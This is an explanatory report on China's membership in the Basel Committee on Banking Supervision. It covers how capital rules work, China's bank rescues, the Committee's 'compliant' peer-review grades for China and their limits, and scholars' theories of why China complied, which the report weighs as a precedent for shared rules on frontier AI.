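# China in the Basel Committee: what it shows about rivals sharing technical rules, and whether it carries over to AI

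## How bank capital rules are agreed in Basel, and how China came to the table

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees minimum standards for banks around the world. Its secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in the Swiss city of Basel, and its best-known work concerns how much of their own money banks must have at stake. China joined in March 2009. It then wrote Basel III, the standards the Committee agreed after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, into its own regulations, and let officials from other member countries check the result. The United States is also a member, so the two rivals have worked on the same technical rules for more than seventeen years. That makes the Committee a possible precedent for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. How good a precedent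 it is depends partly on what members commit to and on the state of China's banks when it joined.

### Why governments limit how far banks may borrow

Banks work mostly with other people's money. They take deposits, borrow from investors, and lend most of the money out. The rest of their funding is capital, which they don't have to repay. It consists mainly of what shareholders paid the bank for their shares and past profits the bank kept. Capital is a source of funds, and the bank lends it out along with the rest. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, therefore warns against saying that banks "hold" capital, which suggests money set aside for emergencies. Capital absorbs the bank's losses. When a borrower defaults, the bank's assets and capital fall by the same amount, but it still owes its depositors in full. If losses exceed its capital, the bank owes more than it owns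 and is insolvent.

A bank can predict some defaults and charge enough interest to cover them. Capital absorbs the losses it did not foresee, which tend to come together in a bad recession. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do, so capital is an expensive way to fund a bank, and managers have a reason to hold little of it. But if the bank fails, outsiders share the damage. Depositors may start to suspect every bank with similar loans, and households and companies can lose access to payments and credit. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), minimum capital requirements are meant to let a bank fail in an orderly way, maintain market confidence and protect depositors without losses to taxpayers. More capital also makes loans more expensive, and regulators still disagree about how much to require.

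Some kinds of capital absorb losses better than others. The BIS's *Definition of capital in Basel III* (2019) ranks common equity, which is mostly ordinary shares and retained profits, as the highest quality because it absorbs losses as soon as they occur. Tier 1 capital consists of common equity and certain perpetual instruments that also absorb losses while the bank is still running. Tier 2 capital is weaker because it absorbs losses only when the bank fails, though it does so before depositors lose anything.

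The amount of capital a bank needs depends on which assets it holds. Regulators multiply the value of each asset by a percentage, called its risk weight, that reflects how likely the asset is to go bad. The results add up to the bank's risk-weighted assets, and its capital ratio is its capital divided by that total. For example, a bank might have 50 in government bonds, weighted 0%, and 50 in loans to companies, weighted 100%, funded by 4 of top-quality capital and 96 of borrowing.

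- Risk-weighted assets: (50 × 0%) + (50 × 100%) = 50
- Capital ratio: 4 ÷ 50 = 8%
- Leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights: 4 ÷ 100 = 4%

Under the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, common equity must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, Tier 1 capital at least 6% and total capital at least 8%. The example bank just passes. If its borrowers default on 1 of the 50 in loans, capital drops to 3 and the ratio to about 6.1%, below the 8% minimum, although 98% of the loans are still good. If the bank instead sells its bonds and lends the proceeds to companies, its risk-weighted assets double and its capital ratio halves to 4%, even though no borrower has defaulted.

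The leverage ratio covers a weakness in this method. A bank that put all its money into bonds weighted 0% would have no risk-weighted assets, so the risk-based rule would let it borrow without limit. The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* standard describes the measure as a simple "backstop" and requires capital of at least 3% of total exposures, however safe the bank believes them to be. The Bank of England reports that average risk weights in Britain have fallen so far that leverage-based requirements are now the tighter constraint for three of the seven major British banks.

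Banks can also game risk weights, because large banks may calculate some of them with their own models if their supervisor approves. The Committee limits this with an output floor, which requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. In the Committee's illustration, a bank's models produce risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard formulas produce 140, so the bank must use 101.5. With 8 of capital, its ratio is then 7.9%, below the required minimum, instead of the 10.5% its own models would give.

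All of this is dull, and that matters for what follows. Banks already have to produce most of these numbers for their accounts, and an outsider can check a country's written rules against the standard line by line.

### A committee without legal force

The central-bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of rich industrial countries, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt and other disturbances in currency and banking markets. Its early work was about who should supervise a bank with branches in several countries. Capital became the main subject in the 1980s, when the Latin American debt crisis made members worry that the big international banks were growing weaker as their risks grew. According to the Committee's own history, a common standard was also meant to remove "a source of competitive inequality" between countries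 with different rules. A government that demanded more capital than its neighbours made its banks more expensive to run, so relative advantage was an issue from the start, even among allies.

Three generations of standards followed:

- **Basel I** (1988) set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets of 8%, which banks had to meet by the end of 1992.
- **Basel II** (2004) tied the requirements more closely to measured risk and added two further "pillars", supervisors' own review of each bank and public disclosure.
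- **Basel III** (2010) demanded more and better capital and introduced the leverage ratio and rules on liquidity, meaning ready access to cash. The Committee completed it in 2017 with a package, known in the United States as the "endgame", that includes the output floor.

None of these is a treaty. Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions "do not have legal force". The Charter is not a treaty either, as the legal chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out, and the Committee is not an international organisation and has no legal personality. Yet even non-member countries have copied its standards into their law.

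Each member institution sends the Committee a senior official, typically a deputy governor or a head of banking supervision, with the authority to commit it. The Committee drafts a standard, normally gives the public 90 days to comment, and decides by consensus without a vote, so in principle any member, large or small, can hold up a text. Major decisions then go to a body of central-bank governors and heads of supervision for endorsement. After that, each member writes the standard into law through its own rule-making process.

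In the Basel Committee's Charter, members promise to apply the standards at home on the agreed timetable and to undergo reviews of whether their rules and supervision match them. The standards are minimums, so a country may be stricter. The Charter contains no penalty for a country that is late or lax, so the Committee uses publicity instead. Since 2012, teams of experts from other members have compared each country's rules with the standards and published what they found, under a peer-review scheme called the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme.

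Moral pressure of this kind has not yet brought every member into line. More than eight years after the Committee finished Basel III, about 75% of member jurisdictions had put the outstanding parts into force or were about to, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). The governors "reaffirmed their expectation" that the rest would follow, and they can do little more than that.

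### From insolvent banks to a seat at the table

China did not help write the first two Basel accords and for years had little use for them. In the planned economy, its banks were bookkeepers for the state. Deng Xiaoping declared in 1979 that "we must turn the banks into real banks", but progress was slow. When Basel I appeared in 1988, China had had a central bank for only four years (Knaack 2017, *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance*). It had no commercial banking law until 1995.

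In the meantime the banks lent to state-owned firms on instruction. In *The challenge of bank restructuring in China*, the economist Nicholas Lardy wrote that the firms used much of this money to pay wages, pensions and taxes, which generate no income to repay a loan. Estimates collected by Guonan Ma, an economist at the BIS, suggest that perhaps 40–50% of all outstanding loans had gone bad at the peak in the late 1990s. In the example above, a bank with 50 in loans and 4 of capital loses all its capital once 8% of the loans are worthless. Knaack describes China's big state banks as technically bankrupt in 1998 and again in 2003.

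The state rescued them both times. Ma (2006), in *Sharing China's Bank Restructuring Bill*, traces the money:

- In 1998 the central bank cut the share of deposits that banks must keep with it from 13% to 9%. The four biggest banks used the cash this released to buy 270 billion yuan (US$33 billion) of special government bonds, and the government handed the proceeds straight back to them as new share capital. Their capital more than doubled, on the strength of a promise by future taxpayers.
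- In 1999 the government moved 1.4 trillion yuan of bad loans, a fifth of the four banks' lending, to four new state-owned companies, at full face value. By the time Ma wrote, those companies had dealt with about half of the loans and recovered 20 cents in cash for each dollar.
- From late 2003 the central bank put US$60 billion of the country's foreign reserves into three of the four banks, by way of a state investment company, Central Huijin. In 2004 and 2005 it also bought another 780 billion yuan of doubtful loans and resold them cheaply. Its loss on those two deals came to nearly 400 billion yuan, some twenty times its own reported capital.

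Ma estimated the headline cost of restructuring the banks so far at up to 22% of China's 2005 output, with taxpayers paying most of it. The bad-loan ratio of the four big banks fell from 26.2% at the end of 2002 to 10.5% three years later. This drop overstates how much their lending improved, since a good deal of it came from moving bad loans off their books.

The government also brought in foreign banks as part-owners of its state banks, partly for their money and partly to learn their methods. HSBC bought 19.9% of Bank of Communications, and four foreign investors, including Royal Bank of Scotland and UBS, together took nearly 17% of Bank of China. The government then listed the banks on the stock exchange. The four largest raised US$74 billion in total from listings in 2005, 2006 and 2010, by Knaack's count. The government kept majority stakes and control, but the banks now had foreign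 shareholders who would want to see their capital ratios.

China also created a specialised supervisor, the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC), in 2003. One of its first acts was to put Basel I into Chinese rules, fifteen years after the Committee had published it. (The government merged the CBRC with the insurance regulator in 2018 to form the CBIRC, and replaced that in 2023 with the National Financial Regulatory Administration, or NFRA. Below, "China's banking regulator" refers to any of the three.) In a 2007 statement, the CBRC called compliance with Basel II "a gradual and long-term course" and told banks to move in phases, each according to its own situation. China was still outside the Committee then and was adopting its rules at its own pace.

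The financial crisis led the Basel Committee to expand. Leaders of the G20, which brings together the largest rich and developing economies, called on the main standard-setting bodies to review their membership. At its meeting of 10–11 March 2009, the Basel Committee (2009) decided to invite China, along with Australia, Brazil, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia. The Financial Stability Forum (2009), a sister body that coordinates financial regulation more broadly, invited China and ten other G20 countries in the same week. On 10 June, the Basel Committee (2009) added Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, as well as Hong Kong and Singapore, which expanded its membership from 13 countries to 27 jurisdictions.

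China joined the Basel Committee alongside other new members. It was invited because it belonged to the G20, after the crisis had embarrassed the countries that wrote the old rules. China did not enter through a bargain with Washington. It did not have to make any public concessions, and the United States did not have to single it out.

China joined just in time for Basel III, which the Committee agreed in December 2010. Knaack notes that this was the first global financial standard negotiated with China at the table. He does not think China shaped it much, and the countries that had written the earlier rules largely wrote these too. China's banks did little business across borders, and its supervisors had far less experience than their American and European colleagues. The CBRC was six years old when it joined.

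China's relative weakness did not last. By 2013 Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, which the state had rescued a decade earlier along with other banks, was the largest bank in the world by Tier 1 capital. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, whose argument Knaack reviews, held that China was already a great power whose economic interests differed from those of the rich countries. He thought the likely results were rival standards, each with its own sponsor, or sham standards that nobody enforced. China instead adopted the common standards. In 2013 a review team led by Luigi Federico Signorini of the Bank of Italy graded its capital rules "compliant" in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013). No law obliged China to accept rules that other countries had largely designed, or to let their officials assess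 its work.

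## What the Committee's peer reviews of China found

The Basel Committee reviewed China's capital rules from January to September 2013 and graded them "compliant", the highest of four possible grades. Most of the published result, the Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), consists of tables that compare paragraphs of the Basel text with articles of Chinese regulations and note any differences. The grade covers less than the word "compliant" suggests. The changes the Chinese regulator made before it received the grade, and those it declined to make, are more informative.

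### How the 2013 review worked

The CBRC, China's banking regulator at the time, first completed a questionnaire assessing its own rules against the Basel text. The reviewers checked its answers, made their own comparison and sent the regulator a list of points where the two sets of rules seemed to differ. They then went through each point with the CBRC in Beijing, where they also met the central bank, several Chinese banks and two accounting firms. After revising their findings, they assigned the grades and sent them to the CBRC, which could comment on them and later on the full draft. A separate review team and a Peer Review Board read the report before the Committee published it.

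Signorini led six technical experts from the German and South Korean supervisors, the Bank of England, the Bank of Italy, the central bank of Brazil and the US Federal Reserve Board. Another American, from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, sat on the team that checked the draft. So US officials examined Chinese bank regulation paragraph by paragraph, with the Chinese government's cooperation, and put their names to the result.

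The reviewers examined mostly public material. The programme counts only binding rules, since banks may ignore a guideline. In China, the reviewers had to decide whether notices were binding, because the CBRC puts its main requirements into "regulations" and much of the detail into lower-ranking notices. They applied seven tests, including whether the notices were freely available, whether banks and supervisors treated them as binding, and whether a court would uphold them. After consulting Chinese banks and accountants as well as the regulator, they concluded that notices counted. This mattered a good deal because the CBRC made its corrections by notice.

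The team worked mainly from the CBRC's own English translations. In a few places, such as the rules on market risk and on public disclosure, it compared the translation with the Chinese original and found it generally appropriate. The CBRC also supplied the data, which it collected on a "best efforts basis" from 12 banks that held about 80% of the country's banking assets. On some points it supplied figures only for the six largest banks, which held about 63%.

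The reviewers needed these numbers to judge whether a difference was "material", meaning that it could noticeably change a bank's capital ratio or give the bank an advantage over foreign competitors. The programme sensibly puts the burden of proof on the country under review, so the CBRC had to show that a gap did not matter. The evidence, however, was the CBRC's own data. Besides its public rules, China gave the reviewers figures and answers to their questions, and it was willing to make changes.

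### Some ninety corrections, then a grade

Rules are "compliant" if they meet all the minimum provisions and contain no material difference that would raise safety concerns or favour the country's international banks. "Largely compliant" means that the rules miss only minor provisions, with limited effect. Below that come "materially non-compliant" and "non-compliant". The team graded 14 components of China's capital rules separately and found 12 of them compliant. It marked two down to largely compliant:

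- **The standardised approach to credit risk**, under which the rules fix the risk weights and banks do not use their own models.
- **Public disclosure**, the third Basel "pillar".

According to *China's implementation of Basel III* (2013), the Basel Committee's press release announcing the result, none of the remaining differences was material "at this point", so the Committee graded China compliant overall.

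The CBRC changed its rules considerably during the review, correcting about 90 deviations, some of which it had found in its self-assessment. It made the corrections in four notices, all issued on 19 July 2013, the cut-off date for the rules that the team would take into account. Three of the notices dealt with particular subjects, such as what banks must publish about their capital. The fourth was a list of more than 60 questions and answers that closed gaps throughout the rulebook.

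Many of these gaps were small omissions, but some would have let banks hold less capital than Basel requires:

- The Committee had agreed in 2009 to keep, for an indefinite period, a floor under the requirements of banks that use their own models. The Chinese rules let the floor lapse three years after a bank got permission to use its models. The CBRC removed the time limit.
- Basel does not let a bank count, as security for a loan, money that the borrower's own subsidiaries or employees owe to the borrower. If the borrower collapses, that money is likely to go with it. The Chinese rules lacked this exclusion, and the CBRC added it.
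- Supervisors have to make sure that banks don't "window-dress" by cutting their trading risks just before a reporting date. This too was missing and went into the questions and answers.

In one case, the CBRC showed the reviewers a draft notice on banks' dealings with clearing houses before issuing the final version. The draft did not mention a Basel ban on using banks' own credit-risk models for such dealings, but the final notice did.

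This is the best evidence in the reviews that outside scrutiny changed anything. Within about six months, a Chinese state agency amended binding national rules after foreign officials had compared them with an international text. The only penalty it faced for not doing so was a lower published grade.

The corrections also demanded fairly little of Chinese banks. Many concerned methods that no Chinese bank was yet using. In March 2013 the CBRC had not allowed any bank to calculate its requirements with its own models, although six had applied to do so for credit risk and market risk. Fixing such a rule early saves the regulator trouble later and doesn't force any bank to raise capital immediately. By contrast, the CBRC did not correct the deviations in the standardised approach to credit risk, which every bank in China used. Credit risk accounted for 91% of the banking system's risk-weighted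 assets. There may be an innocent explanation, since the Chinese rule was then stricter than Basel's on the main point in dispute. But the count of 90 corrections makes the CBRC look more accommodating than it was on the rules that already bound its banks.

The team counted 36 remaining gaps. It considered 29 of them immaterial and seven "potentially material", meaning they could start to matter if circumstances changed. Three of the seven were in disclosure. Chinese rules required a bank to publish its total bad loans and the sum it had set aside against them, but not a breakdown by industry or type of borrower, which an investor would need to judge whether the bank had lent too much to steel mills, for example. Some banks published a breakdown anyway, but the reviewers wanted the rules to require it because lending made up so much of what Chinese banks did.

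China was stricter than Basel in plenty of places, and got no credit for it:

| | Basel minimum | Chinese rule in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity, as a share of risk-weighted assets | 4.5% | 5% |
| Risk weight of home mortgages | 35% | 50% |
| Start of the extra 2.5% "conservation buffer" | 2016 | 2013 |
| Banks covered | Internationally active banks (six in China) | All 511 commercial banks |

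Under the programme's policy, reviewers grade only differences that could weaken the banks or give them an unfair advantage abroad, so a country can't offset a lax rule with a strict one in another area. If it could, reviewers would have to decide how much extra capital on mortgages makes up for a missing disclosure table, which would turn a comparison of texts into a negotiation.

### A rule that was stricter than Basel until a downgrade

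The deviation that most affected the credit-risk grade concerned loans between Chinese banks. Under the Basel option that China had chosen, the risk weight of a claim on a bank rises as the credit rating of the bank's home government falls. China's rules instead fixed the weight at 25% for claims with a maturity of more than three months on other domestic banks, regardless of the country's rating.

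In 2013 Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated China AA– and Moody's gave it the equivalent Aa3. The Basel risk weight was 20% at that rating and 50% one notch lower. With a capital requirement of 8%, a claim of 100 would therefore require capital of 1.6 at the higher rating and 4 at the lower one.

| | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rule, at any rating | 25% | 25 | 2.0 |
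| Basel, at China's 2013 rating | 20% | 20 | 1.6 |
| Basel, after a one-notch downgrade | 50% | 50 | 4.0 |

The Chinese rule therefore required a quarter more capital than Basel before a downgrade and only half as much as Basel after one. A cut by either Moody's or S&P was enough to trigger this change, because Fitch already rated China one notch lower, at A+. When a government has three ratings, Basel II takes the two with the lowest risk weights and applies the higher of those two weights. Fitch's rating made no difference as long as Moody's and S&P both kept theirs.

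The CBRC calculated that after a downgrade, the six largest banks would report capital ratios about 15 basis points (0.15 percentage points) higher, on average, than Basel would allow, because Basel's method would make their risk-weighted assets 1.29% larger. A bank reporting a ratio of 12%, for example, would have roughly 11.85% under Basel's method. The reviewers added another 3–4 basis points for claims on public-sector bodies, which China weighted at a fixed 20%. The combined difference was less than a fifth of a percentage point, too small to make any bank fail at a time when Chinese banks' total capital ratio averaged 13%.

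The reviewers then reduced the figure further by multiplying it by the chance of a downgrade. Using S&P's record of past rating changes, they put the expected overstatement within three years at 3–6 basis points for the most affected large bank, plus 1–2 for public bodies. They justified the overall grade of "compliant" partly by this calculation.

That step is hard to defend, because a bank's ratio would be slightly too cautious before a downgrade and clearly too high afterwards. No bank would ever have had an overstatement of 5 basis points from this cause. Agencies also tend to downgrade a country when its economy or its banks are in difficulty, which is when an overstated ratio does the most harm. The CBRC wrote in its formal response that it was confident that "in the foreseeable future the Chinese economy will remain in good shape". It said it would revise the rules if the rating changed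 significantly, or once the Committee had finished its plan to rely less on rating agencies.

Moody's cut China's rating to A1 in May 2017, and S&P cut it to A+ that September. By the reviewers' reasoning, the Moody's downgrade alone was enough to open the gap. It came less than four years after their report, just outside the three-year period for which they had estimated the risk.

At least some of China's fixed weights were still in place less than two months before the Moody's cut. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2017), a review of China's liquidity rules as of 31 March 2017, records that all public-sector bodies still carried the 20% weight. It is unclear whether the CBRC then kept its promise to revise the rules.

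It is just as unclear whether anyone held the regulator to it. The 2013 team had marked this deviation for re-examination and suggested that China consider a follow-up review. The Committee has done such reviews elsewhere. It reassessed Japan's capital rules, which it had first assessed in 2012, and confirmed their "compliant" grade, according to Finadium's trade-press report *Basel Committee releases assessments on Indonesia, Japan and Singapore*. But the reviews of China that the Committee published in 2016, 2017 and 2019 all dealt with other standards. If the fixed weights did not change, China's biggest banks kept reporting ratios nearly a fifth of a percentage point too high by the Basel measure, based on the 2013 figures, while the overall grade stayed at "compliant". That amount is trivial, but the lack of an automatic follow-up matters for anyone who wants to use peer review on something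 more dangerous than interbank loans.

### What the reviewers did not examine

The 2013 review compared China's rules with the Basel standards. The Committee acknowledges that the team did not assess whether China's banking system was sound or whether the CBRC supervised it well. The team also did not evaluate individual banks' capital levels, how they calculated their ratios, or whether they classified their loans properly.

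One of the 14 components concerns supervision, and China got the top grade for it, but that grade is largely about legal powers. The law allows the CBRC to intervene in a bank that takes too much risk. As an example of its practice, the CBRC said that in early 2013 it ordered a medium-sized bank that had expanded too fast in the interbank market to cut its risks, and stopped the bank from enlarging its balance sheet and branch network. One case chosen by the regulator doesn't show how it treats other banks, and the reviewers did not claim that it does.

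The most serious exclusion is loan classification, because every capital ratio depends on how banks classify their loans. In the earlier example, a bank had lent 50, and a default on a loan of 1 cut its capital ratio from 8% to about 6.1%. If the bank had kept classifying that loan as good, it would still have reported 8%. A reviewer comparing the country's capital rules with the Basel text would find nothing wrong in either case.

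This weakness also affected findings that were within the team's remit. The Basel rules put a risk weight of 150% on the unsecured part of a loan that is more than 90 days overdue, if the bank has set aside less than 20% of the loan against a loss. China had no such rule. The CBRC replied that Chinese banks didn't need one, because it already made them hold reserves of at least 2.5% of all their loans and 150% of their bad ones. Their actual reserves were nearly three times their bad loans. According to the CBRC's data, overdue loans at the six largest banks were only 0.3% of total assets, and the missing rule raised the banks' capital ratios by about a quarter of a basis point. The reviewers accepted this and called the gap immaterial.

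The reviewers were right if the banks counted their bad loans honestly, which the reviewers had no mandate to check. At the end of 2012, Chinese banks reported that 0.95% of their loans were bad. Bank credit had quadrupled in nine years, from 16 trillion to 67 trillion yuan, and fast lending often looks healthy until it slows down. The low figure may have been accurate, but the review gives no grounds for believing or doubting it.

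The team also relied on the CBRC's word about wealth management products. Banks sold these investments to ordinary savers as an alternative to deposits, whose interest rates the authorities capped, and sales had grown quickly. The reviewers asked whether the products resembled securitisations, the repackaged loans that did so much damage in the United States in 2007 and 2008. The CBRC said they did not, because the products did not divide losses among different classes of investor and the banks did not promise to supply them with cash. On that basis the team left them out when it assessed China's securitisation rules. It also left out the three state "policy banks", including China Development Bank, which lend in support of government policy, take no deposits and are not subject to the capital rules.

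The main exclusions come from the design of the programme, which compares written rules, and not from bargaining by China. The International Monetary Fund assesses the quality of bank supervision separately, and published its *Detailed Assessment of Observance of Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* for China in 2017. This division is reasonable, but it means that a "compliant" grade covers only the written rules, so a government could earn it in good faith while its banks hid their losses.

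### Four more reviews and four more top grades

After 2013 the Committee went on to review China's versions of other Basel III standards as they came into effect.

| Published | Standard | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Extra requirements for global systemically important banks | Compliant |
| July 2017 | Liquidity coverage ratio | Compliant |
| November 2019 | Net stable funding ratio | Compliant |
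| November 2019 | Large exposures | Compliant |

The 2016 review concerned banks so large and interconnected that their failure could damage the world's financial system. The Committee assessed together all five jurisdictions that were home to such banks, including China and the United States, according to the Basel Committee's *Systemically important banks* (2016). China's rules for these banks got the top grade, according to the review's abstract, reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D373*. The reviewers also described China's approach to banks that matter mainly at home, but didn't grade it because the Basel text on that subject consists of broad principles. China may have had little to grade, since the CBRC had been working on a framework for such banks in 2013 and the Basel Committee still listed it as "under development" at the end of 2016.

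Adam Farkas of the European Banking Authority led the 2017 liquidity review, and his team again included an American official, this time from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The liquidity coverage ratio is meant to ensure a bank can survive a 30-day run. It divides the assets the bank could quickly turn into cash by the net cash that would flow out over that period, and the result should be at least 100%. China was phasing in the requirement, from 60% in 2014 to 100% by the end of 2018.

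At the end of 2016, the 12 Chinese banks in the sample had 20.7 trillion yuan of liquid assets. In a month of stress they would pay out 27.6 trillion and take in 10.3 trillion, a net outflow of 17.3 trillion, so their ratio of liquid assets to net outflow was 120%. As in 2013, the reviewers worked from translated rules and data the CBRC supplied, and they did not assess the liquidity of individual banks or the quality of supervision.

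The reviewers found no deviations in China's liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) rules. On the main liquidity definitions, they noted only three places where the Chinese text could be clearer. The Basel Committee's *Implementation assessments of the LCR in China* (2017) reports that the United States received the same grade as China on the same day, and that the European Union's grade was one notch lower.

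China improved from 90 corrections to none in four years, but the two reviews are hard to compare. The CBRC may have learned to stay close to the Basel wording before the reviewers arrived, and Farkas's team noted that the Chinese definition of liquid assets closely followed the original. But the liquidity standard is also easier to copy than the capital framework, which is much longer and includes many alternative methods. The visits had also become routine by 2017, when the Chinese authorities' official reply repeated whole sentences from their 2013 reply, including the description of China as "one of the largest emerging economies".

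The 2019 reviews covered two further standards. The net stable funding ratio stops banks from funding long-term loans with money that could be withdrawn overnight, and the large exposures framework limits how much a bank may risk on a single customer or a group of connected customers. The Basel Committee rated China's rules on both as compliant in *RCAP Argentina and China* (2019). In 2013 the Committee had said it would assess China's leverage ratio later, but none of these four reviews covered it.

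Each grade applies to the rules in force on a particular date. The Committee graded China's capital rules "compliant" in 2013, but in 2023 China replaced them with new ones that implement the final Basel III reforms. It is unclear whether the Committee has reviewed the new rules. The review programme is still running, and in October 2025 the Committee renamed its second-lowest grade "partially non-compliant" to make it easier to understand.

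## Why China complied: theories tested against interviews and documents

The peer reviews compared texts, so the reviewers did not have to ask why China had adopted the rules, but the reason matters to anyone who hopes to repeat the experience. If Basel III cost China's banks almost nothing, its adoption is a poor guide to how China would treat a more burdensome standard. The lesson is more encouraging if China wanted foreign regulators' respect enough to accept a burden for it. The evidence mostly supports the low-cost explanation, with some support for the wish for respect. But it comes largely from one scholar with a dozen interviews, and his best example doesn't quite fit the documents.

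### What scholars expected of a rising power

In his 2017 article, Peter Knaack, then a researcher at Oxford, reviews several theories from political science about why countries adopt common financial rules. The theories lead to quite different expectations about China.

Daniel Drezner's prediction of rival or sham standards is based on the size of a country's market. A government with a huge home market has less need for the benefits of adopting somebody else's rules, because foreign companies will want to do business there anyway. It can therefore refuse when the drawbacks are large. If he was right, China should have promoted its own banking standard, or signed up to Basel III and then ignored it.

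Beth Simmons, Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors all stressed the power of the dominant financial centres, in practice the United States and Western Europe. Simmons points out that investors use a bank's capital ratio to judge how safe it is. Once the main centres expect a certain ratio, banks elsewhere that fall short pay more for funding, which gives their governments a reason to adopt the standard. Oatley and Nabors called the first Basel accord "redistributive cooperation" because a common standard can also shift costs onto another country's banks. On this view, China would follow the leaders because staying out was expensive, and it would do no more than it had to.

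Andrew Walter studied how China's neighbours adopted international financial standards. He used the term "mock compliance" for formally adopting a standard while evading it in practice. Governments are most tempted to do this when real compliance is expensive and outsiders can't see the difference, and outsiders did have trouble seeing into the loan books of Chinese banks.

Other scholars expected China to comply in good faith with more or less everything the other members agreed on, because they thought newcomers were especially open to socialisation. The best-known source for this idea is Alastair Iain Johnston, who studied China's behaviour in international institutions from 1980 to 2000. On this view, officials who keep meeting the same foreign colleagues start to share their ideas of good practice and want their esteem.

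None of these theories predicts that a country would exceed the common standard, as China did. Including the conservation buffer, China requires ordinary banks to hold top-quality capital worth 7.5% of risk-weighted assets, compared with 7% under Basel III, and systemically important banks to hold 8.5%. Its minimum leverage ratio is 4% instead of 3%, so a bank's total exposures can reach 25 times its Tier 1 capital, compared with 33 times under Basel III. Knaack counted nine jurisdictions that exceeded Basel III at the time he wrote. All except China and India were rich places with mature financial markets, such as Switzerland, Sweden and Singapore.

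### Twelve regulators and some internal journals

To explain why China complied, Knaack used public reports, the financial press, and internal journals from the research arms of the central bank and of the State Council, China's cabinet. He also interviewed 12 financial regulators in mainland China, Hong Kong, the United States and the European Union between 2012 and 2015.

Knaack describes in *China's Role in Global Financial Regulatory Reform* how he obtained some of this material. He arranged language classes in Beijing around Chinese policy documents on finance, and staff at a research library in Hong Kong helped him find the internal journals. At a conference in Beijing, he met a former securities regulator who agreed to a long interview. In Hong Kong, he spoke to the head of research at the Monetary Authority and to two banking supervisors.

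The interview sample is small, twelve people in four jurisdictions, and the article quotes only three of them: an American, a mainland Chinese and a Hong Kong regulator. Of the three, only the mainland regulator is a direct witness to what Chinese regulators wanted, and that person was talking to a foreign researcher. The internal journals are better evidence in one respect, because their contributors were writing for other Chinese officials and had no reason to impress foreigners. But the journal articles are research papers. They show how some officials thought about bank capital, not why the State Council approved a particular rule.

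Knaack arrived at three explanations for China's compliance. Complying cost Chinese banks little, one camp in the government could use the rules to restrain lending, and both banks and regulators needed a better reputation abroad. He regards the low cost as a condition that made compliance possible and gives most weight to reputation.

### Rules that the banks could already meet

There is strong evidence that China could comply with Basel III easily. Tier 1 capital at China's 17 biggest banks rose from 6% of risk-weighted assets in 2007 to 9.6% in 2010, according to IMF figures that Knaack cites. Their equity was 6% of total assets, well above even China's minimum leverage ratio, which was stricter than Basel III's. Their reserves rose from 118% of bad loans in 2008 to 218% in 2010. By September 2012 they met all of Basel III's capital requirements, while Western banks had persuaded their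 regulators to give them until the end of 2018.

Chinese officials openly expected the new capital requirements to change little for the major banks. When the CBRC announced them in 2011, one of its officials said that these banks largely met them and would not need much new capital, according to *China's Major Banks Meet Strict New Rules*, a report from the Shanghai news outlet Shine. The most quoted example of Chinese strictness is the core minimum, which the CBRC set at 5% when Basel asked for 4.5%. *China's implementing rules on the new regulatory standard for the banking industry* (2011), by the law firm Clifford Chance, reports the regulator's explanation that Chinese banks were already far above 4.5%, so the extra half point would do them no significant harm. Their average was 10.1% at the end of 2010, twice the new minimum.

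The banks owed this position largely to the state, which had rescued them and then sold shares in them shortly before the crisis, so they entered it with plenty of capital. Savers also contributed, because the authorities controlled interest rates on both loans and deposits. This left the banks a margin of 2 to 2.5 percentage points after 2009, compared with an average of about 1.45 elsewhere. By 2013 the four largest Chinese banks were the four most profitable in the world, and banks can keep part of their profits as capital.

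Outside China, the industry fought the new regulations hard. The Institute of International Finance, which lobbies for banks, claimed that they would take more than three percentage points off world economic growth, a figure that independent studies found exaggerated. Knaack heard little dissent in China, where domestic banks had almost 98% of the market and the state owned most of the large ones. But Shine's *China delays tough new capital rules for lenders to 2013* reports that when the CBRC wanted its rules to start in January 2012, lenders warned that they would cut the supply of credit and slow the economy further. With growth at risk, the government postponed the rules by a year and lowered the risk weights for loans to small businesses and individuals, so banks needed less capital for those loans.

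China did not resist Basel III because adjusting to it was a light burden. This fits Drezner's theory that governments weigh the burden of adjusting, and Knaack agrees that they do. Drezner's prediction about China was wrong because he assumed its interests would clash with the standard.

### A brake on lending, eased when growth slowed

Knaack's second explanation is a struggle inside the Chinese government. He borrows from the political scientist Victor Shih, who divided the leadership into "generalists", who want fast local growth and plenty of credit to pay for it, and "technocrats", who care more about inflation and sound banks. The technocrats had led the clean-up of the state banks in the early 2000s, but the generalists became dominant again after the financial crisis. The government announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan (US$586 billion), most of which flowed through the banks.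 Outstanding loans grew by 33% in 2009, and total credit rose from 197% to 229% of annual output.

The technocrats then tried to slow the credit boom. Six times between the start of 2010 and June 2011, the central bank raised the share of deposits that banks must keep with it, to a record 21.5% for the largest banks. Basel III was another way to slow lending, because a capital requirement limits how much a bank can lend for each yuan of capital. Basel III also came with foreign reviewers, which would make it more embarrassing for a later government to relax the rules. Walter, too, thought some over-compliance could make up for the damage the credit boom might do at home.

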